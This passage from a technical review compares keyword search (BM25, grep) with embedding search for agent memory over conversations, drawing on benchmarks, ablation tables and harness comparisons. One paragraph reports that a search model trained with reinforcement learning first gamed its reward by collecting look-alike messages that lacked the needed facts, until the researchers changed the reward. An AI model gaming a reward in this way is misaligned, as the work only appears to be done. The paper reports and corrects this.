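| Facts combined from several documents | 100 | 56.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| LongMemEval | 300 | 45.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 43.3 |
| Which event comes next | 1,500 | 74.6 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Latest version of a fact | 400 | 48.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
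| Latest versions of several linked facts | 400 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Average of the six | | 48.8 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.8 |

BM25 averaged about seven points higher than the three recent embedding models. An older model, Contriever, averaged only 26.8. BM25's lead over the recent models is weak evidence that it works better on conversations. Nearly half of that lead comes from one part, which asks for the latest version of a fact in a numbered list of short statements. Only the LongMemEval part consists of conversations, and there the two OpenAI models beat BM25 by 3 and 5 points, while Qwen3-Embedding-4B trailed it by 2. With 300 questions, differences of that size could easily be chance.

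The evidence for BM25 is stronger on company records. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) has 500 questions to answer from about 500,000 documents generated for an imaginary technology company, of which about 275,000 are Slack discussions. Each method returned ten documents per question, and GPT-5.4 answered from them. BM25 found 68.4% of the needed documents and led to correct answers for 68.8% of the questions. Vector search found 46.0% of the documents and led to correct answers for 51.4% of the questions, even with OpenAI's largest embedding model.

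Surprisingly, BM25 beat vector search on 125 questions that Sun and colleagues worded to avoid the documents' vocabulary, which should favor vector search. Both methods did badly, with BM25 answering 44.8% correctly and vector search 32.8%. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models, which learn from public text, have seen little of a company's project names, abbreviations and chat style. The generated documents also resemble each other more than real ones do, which probably made vector search less accurate. Documents from different topic groups had an average cosine similarity of 0.50, compared with 0.36 in the records of the real company behind the test. The gap between the methods might therefore be smaller in a real company, and smaller again in one person's more varied conversations.

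In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to measure the effect of its size. They kept the questions, the right documents and a set of misleading ones fixed while gradually adding more of the other documents. The score measures how complete an answer is, and an incorrect answer scores zero.

| Documents | BM25 | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 |
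| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 |

Both methods get worse as distractors accumulate, but BM25 keeps about two thirds of its initial score and vector search keeps about half. BM25 already leads by more than 16 points in the smallest collection, which holds 1.7 million tokens, a little more than a LongMemEval-M history. The misleading documents can't easily explain that lead, because Wang and colleagues selected them mostly from texts that BM25 ranked highly, which if anything should hurt BM25. The embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, was small, but Sun and colleagues found a similar gap with a much larger one.

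According to Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues also merged BM25 with vector search by RRF and found no improvement over BM25 alone. This would be expected when one method performs much worse than the other, because RRF weights both lists equally, so the weaker list's mistakes count as much as the stronger list's correct results.

### Why do studies of LoCoMo disagree?

Even on the same ten conversations, one study can find BM25 nearly level with vector search and another can find it far behind. Yuan and colleagues got 59.2% of answers right with BM25 over raw text and 77.9% with vector search. Lysenstøen found BM25 ahead of five embedding models and slightly behind the sixth. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

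| | Yuan and colleagues | Lysenstøen |
|---|---|---|
| Item the search returns | Piece of three messages | Whole session, about 22 messages |
| Results that count | 5 | 1, and separately 5 |
| Embedding model | text-embedding-3-small | Six open models |
| Measure | Answers judged correct | Right session found |
| Questions | 1,540, none adversarial | 1,978, including 446 adversarial |

The data rule out some of these differences as the main cause. The number of results matters little for whole sessions, where the best embedding model led BM25 by 2.4 points when only the first result counted and by 3.0 points when the first five did. Scoring by answers doesn't fully explain the gap either. Yuan and colleagues also had a judge mark each retrieved piece as relevant or not, and it accepted 25.5% of the pieces from vector search and 14.8% of those from BM25, so the gap existed before any model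 wrote an answer.

The choice of questions explains a few points of the difference between the two studies. Without the adversarial questions, on which BM25 does well, Lysenstøen's figures are 61.4% for BM25 and 66.9% for the best embedding model. This widens the gap from 2.4 points to 5.5, still far below the 18.7 points that Yuan and colleagues found.

The embedding model can change which method wins, since Lysenstøen's six models differ by up to 14.5 points. But it could explain the whole disagreement only if text-embedding-3-small were far better than e5-large-v2 at searching conversations, and neither study compares the two. In MemoryAgentBench, text-embedding-3-small beat BM25 by only three points on LongMemEval questions, so an advantage that large is unlikely.

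That leaves item size as the most plausible main cause, though no one has tested it directly on these conversations. A whole session has hundreds of words, so even if the evidence message shares no word with the question, another message nearby may well do so. A piece of three messages has far fewer words that could match. Item size matters less for vector search in these two experiments, because Lysenstøen's version compares the question with single turns even though it returns sessions.

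In line with this, Yuan and colleagues found that storing one summary per session instead of pieces of three messages helped BM25 and hurt vector search. However, summaries also change the wording and leave out details, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size. A proper test would run both methods on the same conversations with the same embedding model, returning single messages, groups of three and whole sessions in turn.

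The way a BM25 index splits and shortens words could also matter, though this is even more speculative. The change of text index in Cognis suggested that two studies that both report "BM25" may use indexes of quite different quality.

### When combining hurts

Merging can also push evidence out of the top results. For Q2, "What was wrong with my vehicle?", BM25 with an index that keeps stopwords ranks T6, the bicycle message, first and T3 second, and it misses T4. The invented vector scores rank T3, T4 and T6 in that order. RRF gives T3 0.03252, T6 0.03227 and T4 0.01613. Vector search alone put both pieces of evidence, T3 and T4, in the first two results, but the merged list puts the bicycle message second and T4 third. If the index drops stopwords, BM25 returns nothing and the merged list keeps the vector order.

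A weighted sum limits this damage if the weight suits the data. In Lysenstøen's LoCoMo experiment, weighted scores reached a Hit@1 of 75.2%, compared with 71.8% for RRF. RRF lost those 3.4 points by not tuning a weight, but it still beat BM25 and vector search alone. On LongMemEval-S, the two ways of merging were indistinguishable.

RRF can also use weights. Cognis multiplies the vector part by 0.7 and the BM25 part by 0.3, and uses k = 10 instead of 60, which makes a high rank count for more. For Q3, with the first vector ranking above, the right answer, T5, would score 0.0867, compared with 0.0788 for T1 and 0.0773 for T2. T5 would then lead by 10% instead of less than 1%.

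Daftari and colleagues say that weighting vector search at 70% and BM25 at 30% beat the alternatives on all four question types they tried. With equal weights, memories that happened to share a word with the question outranked memories with the right meaning. With 80/20, the search missed names the user had typed exactly. They give no scores for these comparisons, so we can't tell how much the choice mattered. Their conclusion roughly agrees with Lysenstøen's, who found that BM25 weights from 25% to 50% worked well. However, both groups tuned on LoCoMo, where vector search does comparatively well. A system for company records would probably need a higher weight for BM25.

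Many memory systems combine the two methods without testing the combination separately. Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *APDMem*, merge BM25 and vector results using RRF with equal weights and k = 60, then raise the score of sessions whose keywords match the question. One match adds a tenth of the top score. RRF scores are so close together that one match would move a session that both methods rank seventh above a session that both rank first but that has no match. *APDMem* answered 87.8% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly with GPT-4.1. Fu and colleagues tested other parts of the system by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove BM25, the vector search or the bonus, so the score doesn't show whether merging helped.

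Adding a reranker to a merged search is common, but it can make the results worse. Lysenstøen used ms-marco-MiniLM-L-6-v2, a reranker trained on questions that people typed into a web search engine, to reorder the top ten sessions from the combination of BM25 and bge-base. Hit@1 fell from 70.1% to 63.3%, a loss of 6.9 points with an uncertainty range of 4.3 to 9.3. Lysenstøen attributes the drop to conversational questions, which often require an inference, being too different from web searches. The setup may also have contributed, because the reranker was given only the best turn of each session. Its order completely replaced the merged one, so BM25's evidence from the rest of the session no longer counted.

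This result comes from one small reranker in one configuration. Reranking considerably raised dialogue scores in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and Yuan and colleagues' hybrid search, which used GPT-5.2 as its reranker, beat plain vector search. The rerankers in those tests probably handle conversational questions better, and GPT-5.2 is a far larger model. But neither study measured how much reranking improves a list that already merges keyword and vector results well. Zhao and colleagues reranked results from a single embedding model, and Yuan and colleagues never ran their combination without the reranker.

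Daftari and colleagues tested Cognis with two rerankers, BGE-2 and one from the company Zero Entropy, and kept everything else the same. BGE-2 scored higher on all four question types, and its judge scores were 0.5 points higher on temporal questions and 4.1 higher on multi-hop ones. The researchers didn't run Cognis without a reranker, so the comparison shows only which of the two is better. They also read 50 wrong answers to temporal questions. In 34%, the search had missed the right memory. In another 22%, the search had found it, but the reranker had placed it below wrong ones.

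## What changes when the agent can search again and again?

Repeated searching helps keyword search the most, because the model can try other words when its first ones find nothing. When the agent can search repeatedly, the choice between keyword and vector search changes accuracy by only a few points in most tests so far. The main exception is the memory system MemPro, which lost about 12 points without keyword search and about 2 without vector search. Repeated searching doesn't always help. On LongMemEval-S, Li and colleagues let an agent search several times but showed it only the turns that matched, and it did worse than an agent that searched once and also saw the turns around each match.

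### The search loop

In agentic search, the model writes the queries itself and decides when it has found enough. The harness usually gives it a search command and a way to save notes, and the work goes in a cycle:

1. The model writes a query, using words from the question or its own guesses.
2. The harness runs the search and returns the results.
3. The model reads the results and saves the useful ones.
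4. If something is missing, the model writes another query, often with words it has just read.
5. When the notes seem sufficient, or the searches run out, the model stops and answers from the notes.

Q2, "What was wrong with my vehicle?", defeated BM25 because none of the six messages contains "wrong" or "vehicle". An agent sees the empty result and can guess what somebody with a faulty vehicle would have written, such as "car", "mechanic" and "brake". With the length correction off, BM25 gives these scores:

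| Turn | "car" | "mechanic" | "brake" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 (mechanic, brakes) | 0 | 1.540 | 1.030 | 2.570 |
| T3 (car, grinding noise) | 1.540 | 0 | 0 | 1.540 |
| T6 (bicycle brake pads) | 0 | 0 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| T1, T2, T5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pieces of evidence now come first in the results. The search also returns T6, but the model can leave it out because it concerns a bicycle.

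Guessing "brake" takes some luck, since the agent doesn't yet know what the fault was. The agent can also find T4 in steps. A search for "car" finds T3, which mentions a garage, so the agent next tries "garage", "mechanic" and "repair", and "mechanic" finds T4. T3 also has a date, 9 April, so the agent can limit the second search to April and May. This excludes T6, which is from June.

Searching repeatedly makes up for keyword search's main weakness without changing the index. BM25 still matches words exactly, but the agent can try synonyms. It can also work around spelling differences. If a grep for "Hendriks" finds nothing, the agent can search for "Hen" and see both Hendricks and Henriksen.

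Repeated search can still fail if the agent never guesses the right word. If the user had called the car by a pet name and written only "she's making that noise again", the agent would have to think of searching for "noise". The agent can also stop too early. For LongMemEval's question about the most recent family trip, a search for "family trip" might return only the session about Hawaii. That looks like a complete answer, so the agent has little reason to look for the later trip to Paris.

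Rewording a query helps vector search less than keyword search, because vector search already places synonyms close together. "What was wrong with my vehicle" and "car trouble" will return much the same list. A second vector search is more useful when it looks for something different, such as the second of two trips the user wants to compare. Rewording won't do much to separate the Hendricks invoice from the Henriksen one, because their vectors are close together whatever the query, but a model that reads both messages can choose correctly.

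### REFIND's four controls

Li and colleagues' REFIND runs this loop on a BM25 index of the original conversation, where each item is one turn, meaning a user message with its reply. The agent can search for at most four rounds, and each search returns five turns by default. The agent only collects evidence. A separate step sorts the saved turns by session and date and has a model answer from them.

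Li and colleagues based REFIND's design on studies of how people find old messages and emails. In one study, participants used keywords in only 39% of their searches and more often moved in small steps from something they had already found. REFIND imitates this with two controls, one that returns the neighbouring turns and one that lets the agent set a date range. The prompt advises the agent to search without dates first, because someone may mention an event again months later.

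The third control ranks whole sessions by the sum of their turns' BM25 scores, then merges this ranking with the ranking of single turns using RRF with k = 60.

If the best-matching turn belongs to the fourth-ranked session, it scores 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320. The second-best turn, from the top session, scores 1/62 + 1/61, or 0.0325, so it ranks higher. This favours turns from sessions that stay on the subject over passing mentions elsewhere, which probably helps more often than it hurts.

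The fourth control leaves out every session that an earlier search returned, so each round returns something new. It has a drawback that Li and colleagues don't measure separately. If a search matches the fifth turn of a long session, the agent sees turns three to seven, and no later search can return the thirtieth. The agent also loses any result it doesn't save before searching again.

In the paper's example, a LongMemEval user asks in March 2023 whether they visited a museum with a friend two months earlier. The agent's first search includes "museum", "friend" and "two months ago". It returns a visit to the Science Museum with a friend in October, a visit to the Natural History Museum with the user's father in February, and a lecture at the History Museum in January. The agent saves seven results, both right and wrong. It then searches only January, excluding the earlier sessions, and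 saves one more. The answer is no, because the user went to a museum in January but didn't mention a friend. The October visit matches the question's words best, so an agent that trusted the top result would probably have said yes.

### How well REFIND did

On the six parts of MemoryAgentBench, REFIND averaged 58.2. HippoRAG 2, the best of the systems that build a structured memory, averaged 53.2, and a single BM25 search with the user's question averaged 48.8. All three used GPT-4o-mini, but Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from the benchmark's paper and didn't rerun them.

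REFIND's gains over a single BM25 search came mainly from documents, where it led by 17 points on single facts and by 13 on facts combined from several documents. On LongMemEval, the only part of the test made of conversations, it got 51.3% of 300 questions right, compared with 45.3% for the single BM25 search. HippoRAG 2 got 50.7%, and a single vector search with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large got 50.3%, which put REFIND ahead by two and three questions. So when a weak model ran the loop, repeated keyword search on conversations did about as well as one vector search.

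The search loop did better with a stronger model. With GPT-5-mini, REFIND averaged 93.2% on 50 questions from LongMemEval-S and 89.3% on 15 questions with longer histories from LongMemEval-M. On the same two sets, GPT-5-mini scored 82.0% and 53.3% when it read the whole history, and 80.0% and 26.7% after one search with text-embedding-3-large.

Li and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time. The figures are averages over three runs, or five for the full system:

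| Version | LongMemEval-S (50 questions) | LongMemEval-M (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REFIND, BM25 | 93.2 | 89.3 |
| Vector search instead of BM25 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| Both, merged by RRF | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| One search, with a query the agent wrote | 84.7 | 68.9 |
| Plain BM25 loop, none of the four controls | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Without neighbouring turns | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Without session ranking | 89.3 | 84.4 |
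| Without date ranges | 91.3 | 84.4 |
| Without skipping sessions already seen | 92.0 | 80.0 |

One answer is worth 2 points in the first column and 6.7 in the second, so BM25 leads vector search by about one question in each set. REFIND's five runs varied more than that, from 88 to 96 on the first set and from 80 to 93.3 on the second. These results can't rank the three search methods, but they do suggest that with this loop and these controls, the choice of method matters little and merging keyword and vector search brings no visible improvement.

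The gain from searching again is clearer. When allowed only one search, the agent got about four fewer answers right out of 50 on the shorter histories and three fewer out of 15 on the longer ones. A longer history has more distractors that can fill the first five places, so a first search is more likely to miss the fact.

On the shorter histories, the plain loop got three fewer answers right than the single-search version, which kept the controls and passed everything it found to the answering model. Missing context probably explains most of this gap, since removing only the neighbouring turns led to almost five fewer correct answers. But on the longer histories, the plain loop got two more answers right.

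Skipping sessions the agent had already seen made little difference on the shorter histories. On the longer ones, removing this control changed the result by 9.3 points (between one and two answers), the largest effect of the four controls. Li and colleagues found that without it, the search kept returning the same sessions until the agent ran out of rounds.

The tests don't show how well a plain loop with vector search would have done, because the vector and merged versions both kept all four controls. The neighbouring turns probably help both keyword and vector search, but they may help one more than the other.

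### Training a model to search embeddings

Jiang, Li and Li (2026) ran the clearest test of repeated vector search in *MemRetriever*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search an embedding-based memory, while another model does the answering. In each of up to six rounds, the search model can send several queries at once, send one targeted query, or review what it has collected. In a review, it drops irrelevant messages and decides whether the rest are enough.

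In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate about 3,000 search records that GPT-4.1-mini had produced. While making these records, Jiang and colleagues saw that queries drifted away from the question after several rounds, and that the model sometimes kept sending almost the same query after a failed search. They had the model follow a plan from the first round, where its reasoning was usually best, and limited the number of rounds.

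The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many searches and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher reward. Each search earned this reward:

reward = share of evidence found after the search − share found before it − a small cost for the queries

The model also lost points for dropping evidence during a review and gained points if the final answer was right. At first, Jiang and colleagues had rewarded it for keeping messages similar to the evidence. It learned to collect messages that looked relevant but didn't contain the needed fact, the same weakness vector search has. They then counted only messages that contained the fact.

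GPT-4.1-mini wrote and judged the answers in the table below. In the last row, a larger general-purpose model replaces the trained one and uses the same three actions.

| Search | LoCoMo Recall@5 | LoCoMo correct | LongMemEval Recall@5 | LongMemEval correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector search | 73.0 | 80.5 | 91.5 | 77.2 |
| 4B model, imitation only | 78.8 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 76.6 |
| 4B model, both stages | 80.6 | 83.0 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
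| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 82.5 | 84.7 | 91.0 | 83.4 |

On LoCoMo, the fully trained model found more of the evidence than a single search did, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. On LongMemEval, accuracy rose by 4.7 points although the model found slightly less of the evidence. Dropping irrelevant messages might explain that gain for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which passed along 355 tokens per question instead of 472, but it doesn't explain the gain for the small model, which passed along 662.

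The model trained only by imitation gave slightly worse answers than a single search did on both tests. So an agent can learn to carry out the steps of a search loop without learning to search well.

### Removing one method from a working agent

Two groups gave an agent both keyword and vector search and then removed one of them. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) describes a system that runs three search loops at once, each over a different store: a timeline of dated events, a graph of people and projects, and a set of curated notes. The system also indexes the original conversations, so the agent can open them when an event lacks detail.

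Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Agent Zero Memory answered 476 of the 500 LongMemEval questions correctly (95.2%) with both keyword search and embeddings. It answered 470 (94.0%) with embeddings only, 468 (93.6%) with a simple grep-style search, and 467 (93.4%) with ranked keyword search, which combined BM25 with fuzzy matching.

Zhu and Wu conclude that the two methods complement each other. That is plausible, but they ran each version once, and differences this small could be chance. REFIND's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over repeated runs on 50 questions. If Agent Zero Memory varies as much per question, its standard deviation on 500 questions would be about 1 point, and two runs of the same version would typically differ by a point or more. Changing the model mattered more than removing a search method. The eight models Zhu and Wu tried with both methods scored between 92.2% and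 95.6%.

The other test found a much larger effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPro*, had a coding agent rewrite a memory system's prompts and code over 15 rounds, keeping the versions that worked best. The final system searches up to five times per question. It can use BM25, embeddings or a lookup by page number, and each of them returns five results by default. Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested the result on 1,386 LoCoMo questions that the coding agent hadn't used:

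| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 84.93 | 77.85 |
| Without BM25 | 72.25 | 65.44 |
| Without embeddings | 82.57 | 75.67 |
| Without page lookup | 84.37 | 77.12 |

With GPT-4o-mini, removing BM25 led to about 176 fewer correct answers, and removing embeddings led to about 33 fewer. These figures are averages over three runs, and the pattern is nearly identical with both models, so chance can't explain the drop from removing BM25.

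### Why do the two tests differ?

The difference probably comes partly from what each system stores. Agent Zero Memory may hold the same fact as an original message, a dated event and a curated note. If one search method misses the message, it may still find the event, which a model has described in other words. MemPro keeps only a one-paragraph abstract of each segment of the history, such as a session. Its instructions tell the model to preserve names, dates, numbers and places, which BM25 matches well. But each paragraph gets only one embedding, which dilutes the separate facts in it.

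Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with single searches on LoCoMo, where session summaries helped BM25 and hurt vector search. But vector search still beat BM25 on the summaries, so storage alone can't explain why MemPro depends so heavily on BM25. The agent's ability to write its own keywords and change them after reading the results may explain much of the rest.

MemPro's prompts and code may also have come to rely on BM25, because Liu and colleagues' coding agent improved the system while all three search methods were available. A version developed without BM25 might have made up some of the loss. The smaller number of results is a less likely cause, because removing either BM25 or embeddings takes away five results per round, but only removing BM25 did much harm.

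The tests also differ in their questions and models. LoCoMo questions usually need more pieces of evidence, so a weaker search has more chances to miss one. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-30B and is probably better at working around a missing tool. To separate these causes, someone would have to remove each search method from both systems and test them with the same questions and model.

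MemPro also shows a limit of repeated search. On LongMemEval questions about something the assistant had said, it got 60.71% right with GPT-4o-mini, while a simple search over the original text got 98.21%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to abstracts that lost the assistant's wording. If an abstract left out the name of a restaurant in Rome, searching the abstracts again won't find it. With Qwen3-30B writing the abstracts, MemPro also reached 98.21%, so the loss depends on how well the model summarises.

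### What happens in document collections?

Some of the strongest results for repeated keyword search come from encyclopedias and web pages, which differ from conversations in important ways. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from REFIND's, studies an approach called direct corpus interaction. The agent explores the files with grep and other command-line tools, without a search index, and opens the parts it wants to read.

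BrowseComp-Plus is a set of 830 hard research questions with about 100,000 documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the questions correctly with command-line tools and 69.0% with a vector search tool. Some of that difference may come from the harness, because the first agent ran in Claude Code and the second in the benchmark's own program. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions, an agent that could only grep and read files got 61% right, and its score rose to 73% when it could use the full set of shell commands. Agents that searched repeatedly got 45% with embeddings and 32% with BM25.

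The command-line agent won without finding more documents. In the smaller test, the version with all the commands reached 28.0% of the right documents on average, compared with 56.7% for the agent with embeddings, but it picked out a much smaller part of each document it reached. In the larger test, the agent with vector search often found the right evidence but didn't make good use of it. Of the 176 questions that only the command-line agent answered correctly, the agent with vector search had found at least one right document for 142 and all of them for 59.

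This advantage may be smaller in conversations. The documents average more than 5,000 words, so jumping to the right lines helps. Most chat messages are a few sentences long, so an agent that searches single turns already gets short texts. An agent whose search returns whole sessions would have more to gain.

*GrepSeek*, the paper about the model trained to search Wikipedia with shell commands, compares keyword and vector search more directly, with and without a loop. It tests several other methods with the same 9-billion-parameter model and three search tools. Scores are out of 100, averaged over eight question-answering tests. Seven of the tests measure word overlap with the right answer, and one uses a judge.

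| Method | BM25 | E5 embeddings | Qwen3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 32.7 | 36.6 | 39.2 |
| IRCoT, an untrained loop | 23.1 | 28.5 | 31.7 |
| Search-O1, an untrained loop | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.7 |
| Search-R1, a trained loop | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.5 |

With one search, the best embeddings beat BM25 by 6.5 points. The lead shrank to about 2 points in the Search-O1 loop and to under 3 in Search-R1. This would fit if rewriting queries helps BM25 when the query and the text use different words. The benefit depends on the loop, though. With every search tool, IRCoT did worse than a single search, and BM25 was still 8.6 points behind.

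GrepSeek, which uses no ranking, averaged 52.3, ahead of every method in the table. That score took both imitation and reinforcement learning. With imitation alone it scored 38.0, slightly below a single search with the best embeddings, much as MemRetriever did on conversations. Reinforcement learning also reduced the average number of commands per question from 3.06 to 2.56, while the agent read about ten lines of each result instead of five.

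Searching files directly gets harder as the collection grows. When Li, Zhang and colleagues doubled the BrowseComp-Plus collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and the agent made more than twice as many tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. One person's history is unlikely to reach that size. The original collection holds about 520 million words, over 900 times the roughly 555,000 words that AI Toolbox estimates for a year of chat.

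## Does grep beat vector search in Claude Code, Codex and similar agents?

Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google are harnesses made mainly for programming. They run in a terminal, where the model can open files and run commands, so an agent can use grep straight away, while vector search needs an embedding model and an index. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, published in May 2026, Sen and colleagues tested whether grep is good enough for such agents. Grep beat vector search in all ten of their main comparisons. But its lead disappeared on average when the harness saved search results to a file instead of showing them to the model, and the paper's second experiment didn't reproduce grep's lead.

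### Ten comparisons

Sen and colleagues tested agents on 116 questions from LongMemEval-S, each with its full history of 39 to 66 sessions. They ran five models, each in its maker's harness and in Chronos, a harness they had built for questions about past conversations. They tested each of the ten pairings of model and harness once with only grep for search and once with only embeddings.

They also varied how the results reached the model. With inline delivery, the harness puts the results directly into the conversation. With file delivery, which the paper calls programmatic, the harness writes them to a file that the model has to find and open. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, and each question is worth 0.86 percentage points.

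| Model | Harness | Vector, inline | Grep, inline | Vector, file | Grep, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
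| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

With inline delivery, grep's lead over vector search ranged from 1.7 points (two questions) for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 23.3 points (27 questions) for Flash-Lite in Chronos. Across the ten rows, grep averaged 83.8% and vector search 72.5%.

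On 116 questions, a score near 85% has a standard error of about 3 points. If two such scores vary independently, the standard error of their difference is about 5 points, so a 7-point lead in a single row could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for ten wins out of ten, but the rows aren't ten independent tests because they share the same questions.

To explain Haiku's 11-point gap in Claude Code, Sen and colleagues suggest that weaker models refine their queries less consistently, which would hurt vector search more than grep. The two Flash-Lite rows, which have the largest gaps, also fit this explanation. But GPT-5.4 had a 17-point gap in Codex, and Haiku had only a 7-point gap in Chronos. The researchers didn't analyse the agents' queries or the turns their searches returned, so this and their other explanations are hypotheses.

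### What a harness changes

With grep and inline delivery, Opus 4.6 answered 108 of the 116 questions correctly in Chronos and 89 in Claude Code. This 16.4-point gap between harnesses is larger than grep's lead over vector search in seven of the ten rows. GPT-5.4, however, scored higher in Codex than in Chronos.

According to *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for evaluating agent memory, a harness runs tool calls, builds the model's context at each step, and controls when and how the agent uses its memory. Each of these can change an answer even when the model and the stored conversations stay the same.

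The prompt is one difference. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced the harness in March 2026, describes how a small model first reads each question and writes up to five instructions for the agent. If the question is which camera lens the user bought most recently, the instructions tell the agent to look for details of lens purchases, especially the latest one. This advice probably makes the agent more likely to keep looking after it finds one lens purchase.

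The tools differ too. Chronos has separate search commands for conversation turns and dated events, while Claude Code has general tools such as Read, Grep and Bash, according to Anthropic's documentation. The model chooses among its tools partly by reading their descriptions, and Anthropic's engineers advise developers to tune the wording of those descriptions and the format of a tool's results.

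The harness also affects when the model stops searching. On Q2, about the faulty vehicle, a prompt that tells the agent to find out how each event ended will probably lead it from T3 to T4 and the worn brakes. If the prompt asks for a quick answer, the agent may stop at the grinding noise.

It is hard to say which of these differences lowered Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code. In the Chronos paper, Sen and colleagues removed parts of their harness one at a time, also on 116 LongMemEval questions. Without the tailored instructions, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.1% to 78.4%, but Opus 4.6's stayed at 94.8%. So the instructions probably don't explain Opus's better result in Chronos.

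Studies of other tasks generally find smaller harness effects. In *Let Agents Design How They Search*, An, Jung and colleagues (2026) kept the model (GPT-5.4 nano) and the web documents fixed while a coding agent improved the search interface. Rewriting only the instructions raised accuracy on 800 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 71.6% to 75.6%, and also adding tools and indexes raised it to 78.4%. In *Harness-1* (2026), GPT-5.4 found more of the needed documents with each richer harness, and its recall was 4 points higher with the richest harness than with the second richest.

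Results from coding tasks disagree about how much the harness matters. *How good is your harness?* analysed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a terminal, and found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The same model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

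### When the results go to a file

File delivery lowered grep's average over the ten pairings from 83.8% to 72.5%, while vector search's average barely changed, from 72.5% to 72.4%. With file delivery, vector search won five of the ten comparisons. It won four of the five in the company harnesses, losing only with Haiku in Claude Code, but grep won four of the five in Chronos.

The largest drop was for GPT-5.4 in Codex, where correct answers with grep fell from 108 to 64. Sen and colleagues point out that file delivery turns one step into several, because the model must find the file, open it, work out what it contains and possibly search again. If the model handles any of these steps badly, a good search doesn't help.

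That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because vector search in Codex also went through a file and lost only 10 correct answers, compared with grep's 44. Without the logs we can only guess, but grep's files may have been longer and harder to read, since a common word can match many lines while a vector search returns a set number of results.

File delivery exists because long results fill up the context window. Claude Code does something similar for hooks, which are scripts that run at set points in a session. According to Anthropic's release notes, when a hook's output exceeds 50K, the harness saves it to disk and gives the model the file's location and a preview. For searches that return a few chat messages, inline delivery is practical and, based on these results, safer.

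Newer models seem to handle files much better. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) gave three coding agents, with their default tools, a single file containing one LoCoMo conversation of 419 messages and asked 152 questions. Pi is an open-source coding agent. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Pi | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 28 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91 | 88 | 91 |
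| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

GPT-4o-mini opened the conversation file for about three quarters of the questions in Codex but almost never in Claude Code. When it didn't open the file, it answered from the question alone. The largest gap between harnesses was 35 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2 points with Opus 5.5.

These results come from one short conversation, with a single run for each combination and a lenient judge. Peng didn't give the agents a vector search tool, so the results don't show which search method is better. They suggest that some of the large harness effects in Sen and colleagues' table would be smaller with newer models.

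### Adding distractor sessions

In their second experiment, Sen and colleagues tested how increasing the amount of irrelevant conversation affects grep and vector search. They used the same 116 questions and limited each history to 5, 10, 20 or 30 sessions, or kept all of it. They always kept the sessions with the evidence and filled the remaining places with distractor sessions from the same history, drawing a new sample for each limit. The experiment leaves out Codex because its runs weren't finished.

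Neither method's scores fell much as the history grew, but four of the nine grep rows look odd. In Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro's grep score is exactly 3.1 points below Opus 4.6's at all five history sizes, and Flash-Lite's is exactly 0.5 points below it. The two Gemini CLI rows follow the same curve, scaled to about 87.5% and 79%. Separate runs would almost never match this closely, so these rows can't count as independent evidence of how distractors affect grep.

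In the other five rows, going from 5 sessions to the full history lowered grep's average from 87.5% to 85.5% and vector search's from 79.7% to 75.9%. The decline was not steady. For example, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 91.4% with grep on 5 sessions, 95.7% on 20 and 94.0% on the full history. Sen and colleagues note that such peaks may come from a lucky sample of distractors.

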